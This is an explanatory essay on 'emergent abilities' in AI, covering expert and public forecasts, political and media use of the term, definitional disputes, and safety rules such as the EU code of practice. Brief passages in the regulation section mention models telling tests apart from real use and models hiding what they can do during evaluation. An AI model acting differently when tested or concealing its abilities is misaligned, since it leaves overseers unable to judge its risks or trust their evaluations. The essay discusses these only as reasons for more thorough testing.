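The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of famous questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both came in 2026. That is consistent with the forecast, but if the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so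 the typical expert would have thought such a result in 2026 unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its panel expected more of AI in spring 2026 than it had nine months earlier. Panel members predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, on which credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. The average expert's prediction rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

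The same panel thought that much broader change was far off. Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI would be able to outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at an affordable price. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates could be right even if the same people keep underestimating test scores, since doing well on a test is much easier than doing every part of a job. But the panel answered before the autumn's proofs.

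### What people hope for and fear

The 2021 definition linked emergence to excitement and to anxiety about unanticipated consequences. Most of the public's anxiety is about consequences that people have predicted for years. In a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 64% feared that AI would take jobs and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. Nearly half (48%) put curing diseases such as cancer among their three greatest hopes. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that fear of AI escaping human control came last, at 27%. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about AI.

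How worried people seem about AI depends on the question. Most people choose job loss when a poll about AI offers it as an answer, but fewer than 1% name technology when asked an open question about the country's biggest problem. The forecasters who expected that share to reach 2% had probably mistaken the concern people express when asked about AI for concern they would raise unprompted.

People who work at an AI company are far more excited about AI's future than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the responding staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

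Anthropic staff and the public roughly agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will progress. About a quarter of each group think AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. This gives little sign that staff know about abilities the public has not seen. Nine in ten staff members expect AI to be able to do such a study by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

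Anthropic's staff have watched several generations of models improve, which may help them judge how quickly AI is progressing. They also profit if other people share their optimism, and people who doubt that progress will be fast are less likely to join such a company. Their forecasts will need to be checked against results, like everyone else's.

NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 39% of adults polled in August expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 44% did when the pollster asked again in September. The first poll had about 11,000 respondents and the second 7,600, so chance alone would rarely produce a five-point difference. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result that September, but nobody has shown that this changed people's minds.

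### The word in public life

By 2023 the term "emergence" had entered political debate. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological dangers, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter criticised a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the companies did not pause.

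The phrase groups emergence, size and unpredictability together, although each can occur without the others. But the letter's main concern did not depend on the word. Testing a model for a serious danger takes time, and six months might not have been enough. As CSET points out, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run a trial of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. They found no clear sign that the models did. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was treating its newest models as capable of giving such help.

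Broadcasters exaggerated more than the campaigners did. In April 2023 the American programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included systems teaching themselves. The programme's example was a Google system that could translate Bengali. It said the system had not been trained to know the language, but critics soon pointed out that Google's own account of its PaLM model listed Bengali in the training text. Bengali made up only about 0.03% of that text's 780 billion tokens, but this still amounted to some 200 million tokens.

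After Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of score explained most apparent jumps in ability, the US House Science Committee wrote that the paper on emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to CSET. The committee overcorrected, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that larger models can do things that smaller ones can't. An official who read the committee's statement might have concluded that new abilities would no longer surprise anyone.

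Later research supports both sides and suggests that some abilities arrive gradually and others suddenly. Berti and colleagues' survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describes a comparison of more than 5,700 models on twelve tests, none of which showed the sudden jump that Wei and colleagues had described. It also describes experiments in which models learned almost nothing from a collection of invented biographies until the collection made up a large enough share of the training text. That threshold remained when the researchers measured loss, which reflects partial progress.

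The survey also notes that journalists tend to use "emergent abilities" for anything a model learns in pretraining without being specifically trained to do it. This is close to the 2021 definition, so ordinary learning will alarm readers who take the term to mean a sudden leap.

### Does the name matter?

Rogers and Luccioni found four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models, two of which are opposites. Some researchers use the term for properties that a model shows without specific training, and others for properties that it learned from its training text, which Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling "learned properties". The third meaning is the familiar one, properties that appear as models get larger, and the fourth adds that they appear suddenly and unpredictably. Rogers and Luccioni think loose language does practical harm, because people who believe that abilities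 appear without a cause may conclude that nobody can say, or needs to say, where a model is safe to use.

They also doubt that passing a new test shows a new ability. Testers usually search the training text only for exact copies of their questions, so a model may have read something very similar. OpenAI may even have trained its models on questions that researchers had earlier sent to them as tests. One well-known study used newly written questions and concluded that GPT-4 had an advanced understanding of other people's minds, but at least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion.

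These are good reasons for researchers to define their terms, but they are less reassuring to a safety tester. A model that can explain how to make a poison is dangerous whether it derived the method or the method was on a web page in its training data that its developers had forgotten. CSET makes the related point that tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A tester who finds no harmful answer may have used the wrong prompt.

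Rogers and Luccioni's objection suggests that developers could avoid some surprises by searching the training text for dangerous subjects before training. The search would not catch tricks that a model discovers during reinforcement learning, which may not appear in any text.

### Rules for abilities nobody has listed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives the unpredictable emergence of new abilities as one reason the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to manage. It also describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use. The report favours several layers of protection, such as testing before release, safeguards in the product and monitoring afterwards, so that one layer may catch a danger that another misses. It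 does not recommend particular laws.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 and about four times the highest threshold in Wei and colleagues' table of emergent abilities. This number is only a rough guide to danger, and the Commission can also add models that fall below it.

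The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A fixed list can miss new dangers, and lists change. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked risks in April 2025, three months before the code required companies to assess manipulation. The code therefore also tells signatories to look for other serious risks, and asks for three kinds of work that bear directly on unforeseen abilities:

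- Open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions, partly to find unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties".
- Serious attempts to draw out a model's full abilities, so that a weak prompt or a model that hides what it can do does not make it look harmless.
- Estimates of when the company expects to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than its existing ones.

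The forecasting record suggests how far to trust those estimates. In 2025, forecasters were often close when predicting results on tests they could follow from month to month, but less accurate about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A company avoids some of the uncertainty outsiders face because it knows its own plans, but it also has an interest in naming a late date.

Anthropic's ordinary tests gave no warning of the 2026 security incidents. Open-ended testing might have given some, but it can still miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. If 500 million people then have one conversation each with the model in the first week after release, it will happen about 50,000 times. The code therefore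 requires signatories to keep monitoring their models after release and to report serious incidents to the authorities.
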